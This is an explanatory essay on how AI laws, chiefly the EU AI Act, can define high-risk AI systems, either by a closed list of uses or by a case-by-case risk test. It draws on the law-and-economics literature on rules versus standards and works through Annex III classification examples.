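# Rules versus standards in classifying high-risk AI systems

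## What high-risk classification decides, and how rules differ from standards

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually reserve their heaviest duties for systems that lawmakers regard as high-risk, such as software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. The legislature therefore has to define which systems are high-risk. It can list the uses in advance, state a general test of risk and leave firms, regulators and courts to apply it to each system, or combine the two approaches. Lawyers and economists call this choice rules versus standards, and have long studied it in fields such as pollution control, accident law and tax.

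The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most fully worked-out example. It sorts AI into four levels, according to the *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The first level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second is high-risk systems. The third includes systems such as chatbots, whose makers mainly have to disclose that people are dealing with a machine. The fourth is everything else, on which the Act imposes no duties. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts this last group at 85% of AI systems, but the Commission made that estimate while preparing its 2021 proposal. The figure predates ChatGPT and is not based on a count of the systems now in use.

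Classifying a system as high-risk triggers most of the Act's duties, and the larger share falls on the provider, roughly the developer. The law professors Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the provider must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the system goes on sale, it must also pass a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements like the one for toys or lifts. Only then may the provider attach the CE mark that lets a product circulate in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the deployer, roughly the professional user, must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least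 six months, and tell workers and the people subject to decisions that the system is in use. For most of these duties, a breach can cost a firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summary.

The boundary of the high-risk category matters a great deal to a firm, because a system just inside it attracts the whole set of duties, while a system just outside attracts none of them or a few much lighter ones. Some of the duties do vary with the risk once a system is inside (human oversight, for instance, has to be commensurate with it). A provider that wrongly believes its system is outside the category risks a fine, while one that wrongly believes its system is inside pays for work the law does not require or keeps a harmless product off the market. The duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December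 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the supporting technical standards were late, a delay recorded in the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025).

The people whom these systems affect have as much at stake, but they do not do the classifying. If an employer's software is high-risk, the employer must tell job applicants that it is in use, and they can obtain an explanation of the decision. Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems, and firms that use them to rate creditworthiness or price insurance, must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, according to the legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. These protections do not apply to systems outside the category. Without them, a rejected applicant may have no way of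 telling whether the rejection was unfair, because, as the European Commission concedes, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act contains no individual right of redress. An affected person can complain to an authority, but must otherwise rely on other laws, such as data protection law, which does not depend on the high-risk label.

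### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Both exist to prevent crashes, but they differ in when someone decides what the driver must do. The authority that sets a speed limit decides in advance, so the driver needs only a road sign and a speedometer. Under the duty of care, nobody has decided in advance whether 50 is too fast for a particular bend in the rain. A court may decide that after an accident, and until then the driver has to guess what it would decide.

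*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), an encyclopedia entry on the economics of law, distinguishes rules from standards solely by when their content is decided. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while others settle the content of a standard when they apply it to the facts. In Kaplow's pollution example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide afterward whether a released substance was hazardous. Similarly, a legislature regulating AI can list "software for ranking job applicants" as high-risk, or it can use a case-by-case test, which puts duties on any system that "poses a significant risk" and leaves others to judge whether the ranking software does.

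Kaplow argues that how finely a law distinguishes between cases is separate from when it does so, which means a rule can draw finer distinctions than a standard. Tax codes are rules, and they draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked simply to name the right tax bill. Negligence is a standard, yet in an ordinary case over a modest sum, neither the parties nor the judge will examine every circumstance that might bear on the answer. Similarly, a list of high-risk AI systems can name dozens of uses with exceptions to each, while a compliance officer may in practice apply a general test of risk by spending an afternoon on a short form.

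Most laws fall somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard. A legislature makes a standard more rule-like when it adds criteria or a partial list, and a court does so whenever it decides a case that later courts will follow. How rule-like a law is also depends on more than its wording. Kaplow observes that if everyone knows judges will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, a vague ban on hazardous substances works almost like a list of the substances in the study. Official guidance on AI can have the same effect. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a firm that finds its own product among the examples has much of the certainty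 that a rule would provide.

Kaplow adds that the difference between rules and standards may not matter when an official decides in advance, as with a licence, because the applicant has a definite answer before acting. Under the AI Act, however, the provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises product safety, may disagree later. A provider that faces a standard must therefore act without knowing how the authority will apply it.

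Laws also combine rules and standards. A driver must obey both the speed limit and the duty of care, so someone doing 45 in thick fog may obey the limit but still breach the duty. The AI Act combines them in several places. Kaminski and Selbst treat its bans as rules that leave little room for interpretation, though the ban on inferring emotions at work has an exception for medical or safety reasons, and someone will have to decide its scope. High-risk status depends largely on a list of uses, but the Act exempts listed systems that pose no "significant risk", which puts a standard inside a rule. The duties that follow are mostly standards too, so a firm can be certain that its system is high-risk but unsure what it must do. For example, accuracy must be "appropriate", and the risk that remains after all precautions must be "acceptable", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up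 text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Technical standards, which are specifications written by private European standards organisations, are supposed to reduce that second kind of doubt. A provider whose system conforms to the officially published ones is presumed to have met the corresponding duties. Despite their name, technical standards are closer to rules in Kaplow's terms, because they supply the detail in advance. According to the European Parliament note, one of them, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

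### How a list can misfit its purpose

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is over-inclusive because it stops a careful driver from going faster on an empty road at four in the morning, which the law's purpose does not require. It is also under-inclusive because it allows driving at 50 in fog, which that purpose would rule out. A rule can have both faults, and correcting the first, for example by raising the limit, may well worsen the second.

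The purpose of classifying AI systems as high-risk is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A list is over-inclusive if it covers harmless software because of the office in which it runs, and under-inclusive if it omits a dangerous use. Both criticisms assume some agreement about what the law is for, which is open to dispute. As Kaminski and Selbst note, the reference to fundamental rights brings in every right in the EU's Charter, and methods that measure physical danger quite well are hard to apply to privacy or free speech. A case-by-case test avoids over- and under-inclusion on paper because its wording follows the law's purpose, but the people who apply it can still include harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

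How much a list leaves out depends partly on whether it is closed or open. A closed list covers only the uses it names until someone formally amends it. An open list gives its entries as examples, usually with a phrase such as "in particular" or "and similar uses", and is partly a standard because a regulator or court can extend it to cases it doesn't name. The EU's list of high-risk uses is closed, although the Commission can add to it within set areas without the full legislative procedure. The Commission states that the examples in its draft guidelines are not exhaustive.

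### Who answers for a system, and what the law classifies

The legal definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* text are a little wider than "developer" and "user". A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system in the course of its work, which excludes private use at home. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool and then uses it is both. According to the European Commission draft guidelines, a company may also take on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

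It is also hard to decide whether the law should classify models, systems or uses. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. It needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, which is the product people work with. A use is what somebody does with that product. The same language model might be part of a customer-service chat, a programming aid and a program that scores job applicants. If the law classified the model, all three products would fall in the same category. If it classified by use, it could single out the scoring program, but regulators would then have to deal with customers who use the other two products for purposes of their own.

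The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many different systems, according to their capabilities. The high-risk label applies to the system but depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A provider can therefore classify its product before any customer has used it, but the classification depends heavily on documents that the provider itself writes. Kaminski and Selbst trace this approach to a picture of AI in which one actor develops a system and another uses it for a specific purpose. They argue that the picture does not fit general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants, which can themselves serve many purposes.

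### Four cases

A tool that ranks job applicants is the easiest to classify of four products that illustrate the difficulties. Its provider sells and advertises it for one purpose, and lawmakers plainly had it in mind, since the European Commission overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The harm is also easy to picture, because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The tool would probably count as high-risk under either a list or a general test of risk.

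A visa office might buy a tool that has learned from examples to recognise when the same application has been scanned twice. The task is clerical, but the office's decisions can change the course of a person's life. Someone who classifies by setting will be inclined to worry about the tool, while someone who classifies by task will not. Yet even clerical work can cause harm, because an official may decide a case on the wrong papers if the tool wrongly treats two applicants' files as one.

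A companion chatbot, which talks with its user as a friend or partner might, is hard to classify for another reason. It decides nothing about a job, a loan or a permit, and there is often no employer or public office between the provider and the user. Any harm may build slowly over months of conversation, and the same product could comfort one person and isolate another. Lawmakers cannot easily define such a risk in advance by naming a task. Someone applying a general test would have to judge a product whose effects depend heavily on who is using it.

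Finally, a recruiter pastes twenty CVs into a general assistant and asks which five candidates to interview. The applicants face much the same risk as they would from the ranking tool, but the provider sold an all-purpose product, perhaps without mentioning hiring, and the recruiter decided to use it for that. Classification then depends on whose purpose counts and on how much the provider should have foreseen. An authority that starts from the provider's documents may well reach a different answer from one that starts from what the recruiter did.

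## When rules cost less than standards

Working out whether a hiring tool or a companion chatbot is high-risk takes time and money, however the legislature writes the law. If the law lists high-risk systems, legislators and their advisers do most of that work once, before it takes effect. Under a case-by-case test, each provider does some of the work for its own system, and an authority repeats it for the systems it checks. Economists who study rules and standards compare the total cost of the two arrangements, including the harm from wrong answers.

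Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) made one of the earliest comparisons of this kind. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) adapted its categories of cost to the regulations of American government agencies. Diver's categories are the rate at which people comply, the cases that a rule wrongly catches or misses, the cost of making the rule, and the cost of applying it. More precise wording usually improves compliance and makes a rule cheaper to apply, because people can tell what it requires and officials can settle disputes quickly. But it usually costs more to produce, because the rule-maker has to learn more about the likely effects, and legislators who would all vote for "the public interest" may disagree about where to draw a line. Diver therefore expects large bodies with divergent values to prefer vague wording. A parliament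 might adopt "significant risk" simply because its members cannot agree on a list, even if a list would be cheaper for everyone else.

### Three ways to retire a pilot

Diver illustrates the trade-offs with a regulator who wants airline pilots to retire once the risk of the accidents they might cause outweighs the saving from not training replacements. The regulator could ban pilots from flying commercial airliners after they turn 60, as American aviation regulators did in 1959. It could bar anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident from flying. Or it could publish tables that disqualify particular combinations of factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight.

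Diver compares such wordings by asking whether they are transparent, accessible and congruent. A rule is transparent if its words have a definite meaning that readers agree on, accessible if they can apply it to a real situation without undue effort, and congruent if its results match the policy behind it. The age limit is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" looks congruent, but people will interpret it differently, and judging it may require as many inquiries as the tables do. The tables leave little to opinion and may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

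Exceptions do not remove the difficulty. To exempt unusually fit 60-year-olds, the regulator has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Telling officials to consider a pilot's age, alertness and experience also helps little, because they still do not know how much weight to give each factor. Legislators who attach a list of factors to "significant risk" in an AI law face the same problem.

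Diver suggests that researchers could measure the three qualities, at some expense, by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of people who have to use a rule. The share of answers that match the rule-maker's own would indicate how congruent the rule is, the level of agreement among respondents would indicate how transparent it is, and the time they take to answer would indicate how accessible it is. A law could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, compliance officers might agree within minutes that a list covers the visa office's tool for spotting duplicate scans, even though the legislators never meant to burden it.

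### Writing, learning and applying the law

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards when lawmakers write a law, when people learn what it requires, and when officials apply it to past conduct. A rule costs more to write than a standard, but less to learn and apply.

In Kaplow's pollution example, lawmakers need studies of which substances are dangerous, and in what amounts, before they can list them. A general ban spares them that expense, at least for now. But a factory owner who wants to discharge a chemical must then investigate its dangers and guess how a court will judge the evidence, instead of simply checking a list. If the matter goes to court, the judge must make a similar inquiry.

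Rules also affect behavior. Kaplow argues that when firms can find out cheaply what the law requires of them, fewer give up harmless activities for fear of a penalty, and fewer go ahead with harmful ones in the mistaken belief that a penalty is unlikely. This can hold even if a court applying a standard would draw finer distinctions than the rule does, because firms cannot act on distinctions they cannot predict.

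These savings are more likely to justify the cost of writing a rule when the same situation arises often, because lawmakers pay for the drafting once and the savings recur each time someone consults or applies the rule. Kaplow gives the example of disposing of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Many small businesses handle these fluids, but few could work out the environmental effects themselves, and it would be wasteful for each to try, so the law should specify in advance how to dispose of them. If hardly anyone uses a substance, drafters might spend money on a situation that never occurs, so it makes more sense to wait until a case arises. A standard also becomes more attractive when conduct varies, because drafters would need many rules to cover what one standard can.

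*Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, by the law professor Eric Posner (1997; not the Posner of the 1974 paper), restates the comparison as a series of calculations. In the simplest case, where nobody studies the law before acting, the legislature compares the one-time cost of writing a rule with the cost of enforcing a standard multiplied by the number of accidents it expects. If people would take legal advice under either a rule or a standard, the legal fees they would pay under the standard also count in favour of a rule. If they would take advice only about a rule, because it is cheaper to look up, the legislature also has to count the accidents that their better-informed precautions would prevent as a benefit of the rule. A real population includes all these kinds of people, so the answer also depends on how many there are of each.

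The number of court cases is a poor guide to how often a situation arises. Kaplow points out that a clear rule may produce hardly any litigation because countless people obey it, while some of the many disputes about negligence turn on circumstances unlikely to recur. For an AI law, the relevant number is therefore how many systems have providers who need to know whether their system is high-risk, including systems that turn out not to be, rather than how many fines or investigations there are.

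Kaplow doubts that a legislature saves much work by passing a standard and letting the courts turn it into rules through precedent. The courts eventually have to do that work, and until they do, everyone goes without guidance. Delay is worthwhile if it brings better information, but a lawsuit provides only one example, which may be unusual, and a study commissioned at the start may well reveal more. Lawmakers can also revise a rule later, although the prospect of revision makes it less useful in the meantime.

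### How detailed a rule should be

A detailed rule may fit its purpose better than a standard does. Rules seem inevitably worse only if we compare a crude rule with a standard that someone applies with perfect care. No age limit is a good measure of who can fly safely, but Diver's medical tables are also a rule, and they might well sort pilots better than a busy official who has an hour to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. This is why Kaplow's separation of timing from complexity matters in practice. A list may be over-inclusive simply because its drafters drew too few distinctions, and they can add more.

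The case for writing a detailed rule is stronger when the conduct it governs is frequent. Everyone who later relies on the rule benefits from the care its drafters took, whereas an official applying a standard to one firm has little reason to examine every relevant fact unless the decision will set a precedent. Kaplow therefore expects that, where the same questions keep coming up, rules will contain finer distinctions than officials draw when they apply standards.

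Detailed rules also have costs, which Kaplow analysed separately in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Rules*. In that model, each firm decides whether learning the details is worth the expense. A firm that would gain little from an activity may give it up, and one that would gain a great deal may go ahead regardless of the law. Firms in between pay to learn the details and then act on what they find. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which roads drivers may use to carry hazardous substances. Most drivers never carry any and ignore the rules, while companies that carry them regularly learn the rules. Heavy spending on compliance therefore doesn't prove that a law is too complicated, since the firms that spend the money may be the ones whose conduct matters most.

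The same reasoning applies to a long list of AI uses. Makers of photo-editing software can ignore the entries on recruitment, while sellers of hiring tools will study them closely. Extra detail is less worthwhile when it would change few providers' behavior but an authority must spend money to establish the facts in every case.

Adding detail to a rule also cannot account for facts that nobody foresaw. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, accepts that lawmakers can refine a rule with exceptions and sub-rules, but observes that even a complex rule will sometimes overlook a circumstance that turns out to matter. How much this matters depends on how serious the resulting mistakes are. A ban on leaving any rubbish in a park covers biodegradable scraps that would do no harm, but picnickers can easily take them home. Over-inclusion is much more burdensome under the AI Act because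 of the duties that come with the high-risk label.

### Standards that people already understand

Korobkin points out that a standard can be easier to learn than a rule. Suppose a manufacturer wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law allows "reasonable" disposal, meaning that the benefits exceed the costs, the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of alternatives. If the law instead allows disposal that is commercially reasonable, meaning what other firms in the business do, the manufacturer probably knows already what is allowed. It may find that standard easier to follow than a long, complicated rule.

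A case-by-case test for AI could be similarly cheap where the industry has a settled understanding of risk. Manufacturers of medical devices, for example, have long assessed physical danger. It is less clear what a provider of companion chatbots could consult to decide whether months of conversation pose a "significant risk" to someone's fundamental rights. That provider is closer to the manufacturer in the landfill case, which has to commission a study.

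Korobkin qualifies the economic analysis mainly with evidence from psychology. People do not always judge their own situation as rationally as economists assume, and the resulting biases mostly count against standards. In one set of experiments, researchers gave people the facts of a lawsuit and asked them to play either the plaintiff or the defendant. Participants tended to think the facts favoured whichever side they played. A provider that classifies its own product under a vague test is in much the same position, with more at stake. Economists have traditionally predicted that cautious firms will respond to uncertainty by doing more than the law requires. Self-serving judgement tends to make firms do less, so a standard may discourage fewer harmless products than economists would expect but let through more harmful ones.

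Officials have a different bias, hindsight. People who know that something happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, and Korobkin infers that those who use standards after the event may systematically apply them too broadly. An authority that first examines a chatbot after a user has been harmed may be too ready to find that the risk was always significant. The effect should be weaker for a list, because whether a product was on the list doesn't depend on the outcome.

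### A worked illustration

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a legislature would spend €20 million more on writing a list of high-risk uses than on writing a case-by-case test. The list saves providers €7,000 in legal advice per system. An authority reviews 5% of systems, and each review costs €30,000 less with a list, which saves an average of €1,500 per system. The total saving is €8,500 per system, so the list pays for itself if the law applies to more than about 2,350 systems (€20 million divided by €8,500).

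This assumes that the list and the test make mistakes equally often. If the list's error rate is 4 percentage points higher and each mistake costs €100,000, the extra mistakes cost an average of €4,000 per system. The net saving falls to €4,500 per system, and the list needs about 4,440 systems to break even. If each mistake costs €250,000, the extra mistakes cost €10,000 per system, which is more than the list saves, so the list never breaks even and each additional system adds to the net loss.

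In general, the list breaks even at F ÷ (A + pE − mD) systems. F is the extra cost of writing the list, A the advice saved per system, p the share of systems that the authority reviews, E the saving per review, m the additional share of systems that the list misclassifies compared with the test, and D the cost of each mistake. If the bracketed sum is zero or negative, the list never breaks even. A carefully drafted list may misclassify fewer systems than the test, in which case m is negative, which increases the saving.

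| Mistakes under the list, compared with the test | Cost of each mistake | Net saving per system | Systems needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points fewer | €100,000 | €12,500 | 1,600 |
| Equally many | Any | €8,500 | About 2,350 |
| 4 points more | €100,000 | €4,500 | About 4,440 |
| 4 points more | €250,000 | −€1,500 | None |

Doubling the cost of drafting the list doubles the number of systems needed to break even, but if mistakes are expensive enough, the list never breaks even. With a mistake rate 4 percentage points higher than the test's, that happens once each mistake costs more than €212,500. Below that figure, the list saves money only if the market is large enough. For 3,000 systems, the list would save €5.5 million overall if its mistake rate were no higher than the test's, but lose €6.5 million if the rate were 4 points higher and each mistake cost €100,000.

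The result also depends on whose costs the legislature counts. Kaplow notes that regulators may care more about their own expenses than about those of private firms. Even if the whole €1,500 of enforcement savings went to the authority, an authority that ignored providers' legal bills would favour the list only if there were more than 13,000 systems. Below that number, it would prefer the test, including in many cases where the list is cheaper for society as a whole.

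Eric Posner objects to this kind of calculation because a real legislature would have trouble filling in these numbers. If it studied hiring tools closely enough to know how often a list would misclassify them and at what cost, it would have most of the information needed to write a good list, so it might as well write one. If it studied only the choice between a rule and a standard, it would first have to decide whether that study was worth the money, then whether to study that decision, and so on without end. Posner adds that in practice legislatures do none of this and generally copy earlier laws.

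The objection is strongest against claims to have calculated the right answer and weaker against rough comparisons, because some of the numbers are much easier to obtain than others. For example, a legislature can find out that many firms sell hiring tools well before it knows which of those tools are dangerous. Korobkin takes the similarly modest view that economic analysis identifies the relevant considerations but not how to weigh them, so the choice between rules and standards may itself be better suited to a standard than to a rule.

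### How well the analysis fits AI

Some AI products meet Kaplow's condition of frequent, similar conduct. Many firms sell software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and a single list entry can classify all of these products. The comparison with dry cleaning is imperfect, however, because software is easy to copy. Every dry cleaner has to dispose of its own fluids, but one provider can classify its hiring tool once and sell it to thousands of employers, most of whom will presumably rely on that classification. The cost of a list may therefore be spread over relatively few systems, even if they affect an enormous number of people. A mistake about a single system can affect every applicant it ranks, so each mistake may do great harm. The choice between a list and a test therefore depends heavily on which would produce fewer mistakes.

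Systems with the same use may also pose different risks. One hiring tool might reject applicants automatically while another only suggests a ranking. Diver describes a similar problem in pollution control, where the same discharge can do far more harm in one stream than in another. Where such differences make mistakes serious, Diver expects sensible policymakers to choose either flexible or intricate rules. For AI, that could mean a case-by-case test or a list with finer distinctions. The list is the better choice if hiring tools fall into a few familiar types that drafters can describe, and the case-by-case test is better if nearly every tool is unusual.

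Who has the information also matters. A government can investigate facts about a whole class of products once on everyone's behalf, such as whether automated ranking tends to disadvantage older applicants. Other facts concern a particular system, and legislators don't know them when they write a list. The provider knows what data it used and how often the system makes errors, and the deployer knows whether staff really check the results.

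According to Kaplow, self-reporting tends to be efficient when firms can learn the relevant facts much more cheaply than the government can. This supports having providers classify their own systems, as the AI Act does. But Kaplow warns that more detailed law may lead self-reporting firms to spend money on deciding how best to describe their conduct rather than on improving it. For example, a provider might pay for a legal opinion on the wording of its sales brochure without changing the product.

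Firms also usually know better than officials how much precautions cost them. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, see this as a possible advantage of standards. A regulator who writes a rule must estimate the costs from public information, while one who uses a standard can learn from what firms do before settling the requirement. But in the meantime, firms may spend too much or have to modify a product later at extra expense, and they have a reason to act in ways that mislead the regulator.

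The cost of a mistake is the hardest figure to estimate. Diver could describe a dangerous pilot by the probability and consequences of an accident. An economist could estimate the wages that a wrongly rejected job applicant loses, but there is no market price for losing one's privacy or being refused a visa because of someone else's file. Reasonable people could put the cost of such harms well below or well above €212,500, the point at which the answer changes in the illustration.

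Others would object to setting a price at all. Korobkin acknowledges that the economic analysis leaves out arguments from rights, and imagines a town that protects sleepers from all noise at night as a matter of principle, however much revellers would enjoy being loud. A legislature that thinks of fundamental rights this way could still use part of the analysis, by deciding how many dangerous systems it is prepared to miss and then looking for the cheapest law that stays within that limit.

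Even a legislature willing to count every loss will tend to overstate the losses from over-inclusion relative to those from under-inclusion, which are harder to see. When the law wrongly includes a system, the provider can produce the bills for its audits and documentation. But applicants treated unfairly by a system the law wrongly leaves out may never learn that software was involved.

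## The case for a closed list of high-risk uses

When the European Commission was preparing its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, it considered putting only general criteria of risk in the law and leaving each provider to apply them to its own system. It accepted that this might catch dangerous uses that its own list missed, but it chose the list because general criteria would leave firms unsure whether the law applied to them and make them spend more to find out. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) records that national leaders, meeting as the European Council, had already called in October 2020 for a "clear determination" of the AI applications that should count as high-risk.

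The argument for a list has five premises:

1. Heavy duties should apply only to systems whose risks are serious enough to justify the burden.
2. Providers need to know before launch whether the duties apply, because they must meet them by then.
3. A list of uses tells providers this more reliably than a general test does.
4. A single list is more likely than a general test to give the same answer in every member state.
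5. Deciding which harms are serious enough is a value judgement, and elected representatives should make it.

If these premises are true, lawmakers have good reason to name the high-risk uses themselves. They also have a reason to close the list, because under an open list, a provider whose product is not listed must still guess whether a court will find it similar to a listed use. The argument depends on lawmakers being able to identify most of the dangerous uses in advance. If they can't, even a clear list may protect too few people.

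### AI in regulated products

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in either of two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, and Article 6(2) covers systems intended for particular uses, such as recruitment. A system that fits neither provision is not high-risk, however much harm it turns out to do.

Article 6(1) relies on Annex I, which lists EU laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system must meet two conditions to be high-risk under Article 6(1). It must be a product that one of these laws covers, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product.

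Some of these laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows officially published technical standards. The Commission still counts such products as meeting the second condition, because the law has singled them out for closer scrutiny. Otherwise, a toy maker could change its product's classification by choosing a different procedure. The manufacturer may still use the internal check, since the high-risk label does not by itself force it to hire an outside body.

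Lawmakers can therefore reuse earlier decisions about physical danger. The law on lifts already specifies which lifts need outside scrutiny, so the AI Act does not have to. The remaining question is whether the AI matters for safety. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone comes too close clearly does, because its purpose is to prevent injury, while a program that recommends music in a connected toy does not. The draft guidelines also discuss software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but the Commission would treat it as a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide.

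The gas appliance shows that a closed list of laws can still require a judgement about danger. Lawmakers came to think that the Act's definition of a safety component was too uncertain, and they amended it in the Digital Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes this package, in force since 27 July 2026, as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the old definition did not let providers determine whether their systems qualified and risked making too many of them high-risk. It adds that a system meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance has no safety function. The Commission's draft guidelines predate the change, so the final version may treat borderline examples such as the gas appliance differently.

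The detailed requirements for a high-risk product may come from another law. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, and lawmakers are to write equivalent ones into the laws on those products. The Omnibus did something similar for machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now be in the machinery law.

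### The list of uses

Annex III, on which Article 6(2) relies, names eight areas of life and 25 uses within them. The European Commission's draft guidelines call this list exhaustive. In shortened form, the uses are:

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; sorting people into categories; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
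| Education | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning; assessing what level of education suits someone; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruiting or selecting people; managing workers |
| Essential services | Assessing eligibility for public benefits; scoring people's credit; assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance; handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing who may become a victim; polygraphs; evaluating evidence; predicting offences; profiling people during investigations |
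| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; assessing the risk that a traveller poses; examining visa, asylum and residence applications; identifying people, except by verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges or dispute resolution bodies; influencing elections or referendums |

A system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of the listed areas. Software that forecasts how many staff a shop will need in December relates to employment, but it neither selects anyone nor evaluates individual workers, so it is probably outside the list. The draft guidelines give a similar example from lending. A system that scores people's credit is on the list, while one that assesses companies solely from their business data and accounts is not, because the entry covers only natural persons.

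The Commission had earlier considered starting from whole sectors, as the European Parliament also suggested, but decided that sectors were too broad to help much. A court may use AI only to manage documents, and a dangerous application may appear in a sector that nobody thought risky. Listing specific uses draws finer distinctions, in line with Kaplow's point that a rule need not be crude. The Act refines the list further through an exception, known as the filter, for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

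### Classifying the applicant-ranking tool

The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants would first ask whether the tool is an AI system. Under the Act's definition, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations. A tool that has learned from past hiring decisions does this, but a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience may well not.

Article 6(1) does not apply here because the tool is neither a regulated product nor part of one, so the provider compares the tool's intended purpose with the entries in Annex III. If that purpose is to rank applicants, the tool falls under point 4(a), on recruitment and selection. The European Commission's online help desk for the Act names automated job matching and ranking tools that analyse and filter candidates.

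The tool would still be high-risk if the provider told recruiters to make the final decision themselves. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. The filter probably would not exempt the tool either, because it excludes systems that profile people, and a tool that evaluates applicants from their personal data normally does so.

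The provider did not have to estimate how often the tool wrongly rejects good candidates, or how much harm a rejection does, because lawmakers had already settled that question for the whole group. A carefully tested tool therefore gets the same label as a careless one. The lawmakers' reason, given in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 57*), is that such systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers.

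### Knowing the answer before launch

Some of the duties are hard to meet after launch. If a firm learns only then that its training data should have met quality requirements, it may have to rebuild much of the product. With a list, the firm can check whether a product is high-risk while still planning it, then budget for the duties or choose a different purpose.

The main advantage of a list is that providers can classify a system using what they already know. A firm knows whether it intends to sell a hiring tool, but it knows much less about how thousands of employers will use the tool, how many applicants it will harm and whether an official will consider the total harm "significant".

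Cabral, a critic of the list, grants in the *Nordic Journal of European Law* that the approach in theory gives businesses more legal certainty, but doubts that it is flexible enough to keep up with new risks to fundamental rights.

The certainty is far from complete, however. The Commission published its draft guidelines on Annex III in May 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, and they run to more than 140 pages. Entries that need so much commentary are not self-explanatory. Still, only about nine of those pages concern recruitment, and a provider of hiring software that remains unsure can ask the help desk or a market surveillance authority, according to the Commission's chapter on general principles.

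### The same answer in every member state

Firms that sell software in one EU country usually want to sell it in others. The European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), the preamble to the proposal, says the law is meant to create a uniform legal framework that lets AI products move freely across borders and prevents member states from adding their own restrictions. The draft guidelines accordingly say that classification under Annex III has a "uniform effect" throughout the EU, so a ranking tool covered by the recruitment entry in Portugal is also covered in Finland.

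A general test would have the same wording in every country, but the authorities in each would have to decide for themselves how much risk is significant, and the Court of Justice might take years to resolve their differences. A list leaves them less to disagree about. They might still disagree over what "recruitment" includes, but they would not have to agree on how bad it is to lose a job opportunity.

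Data protection law shows what can happen without a single list. It requires organisations to assess certain risky uses of personal data in advance, and national authorities publish their own lists of cases that require an assessment. *Annex III index*, which compares those lists with the AI Act's, matches smart electricity meters to required assessments in Hungary, Poland and Romania. The example supports the narrow point that one list for the whole EU avoids disagreements that national lists create. It does not show that lists are more consistent than tests, because the differences here are between lists.

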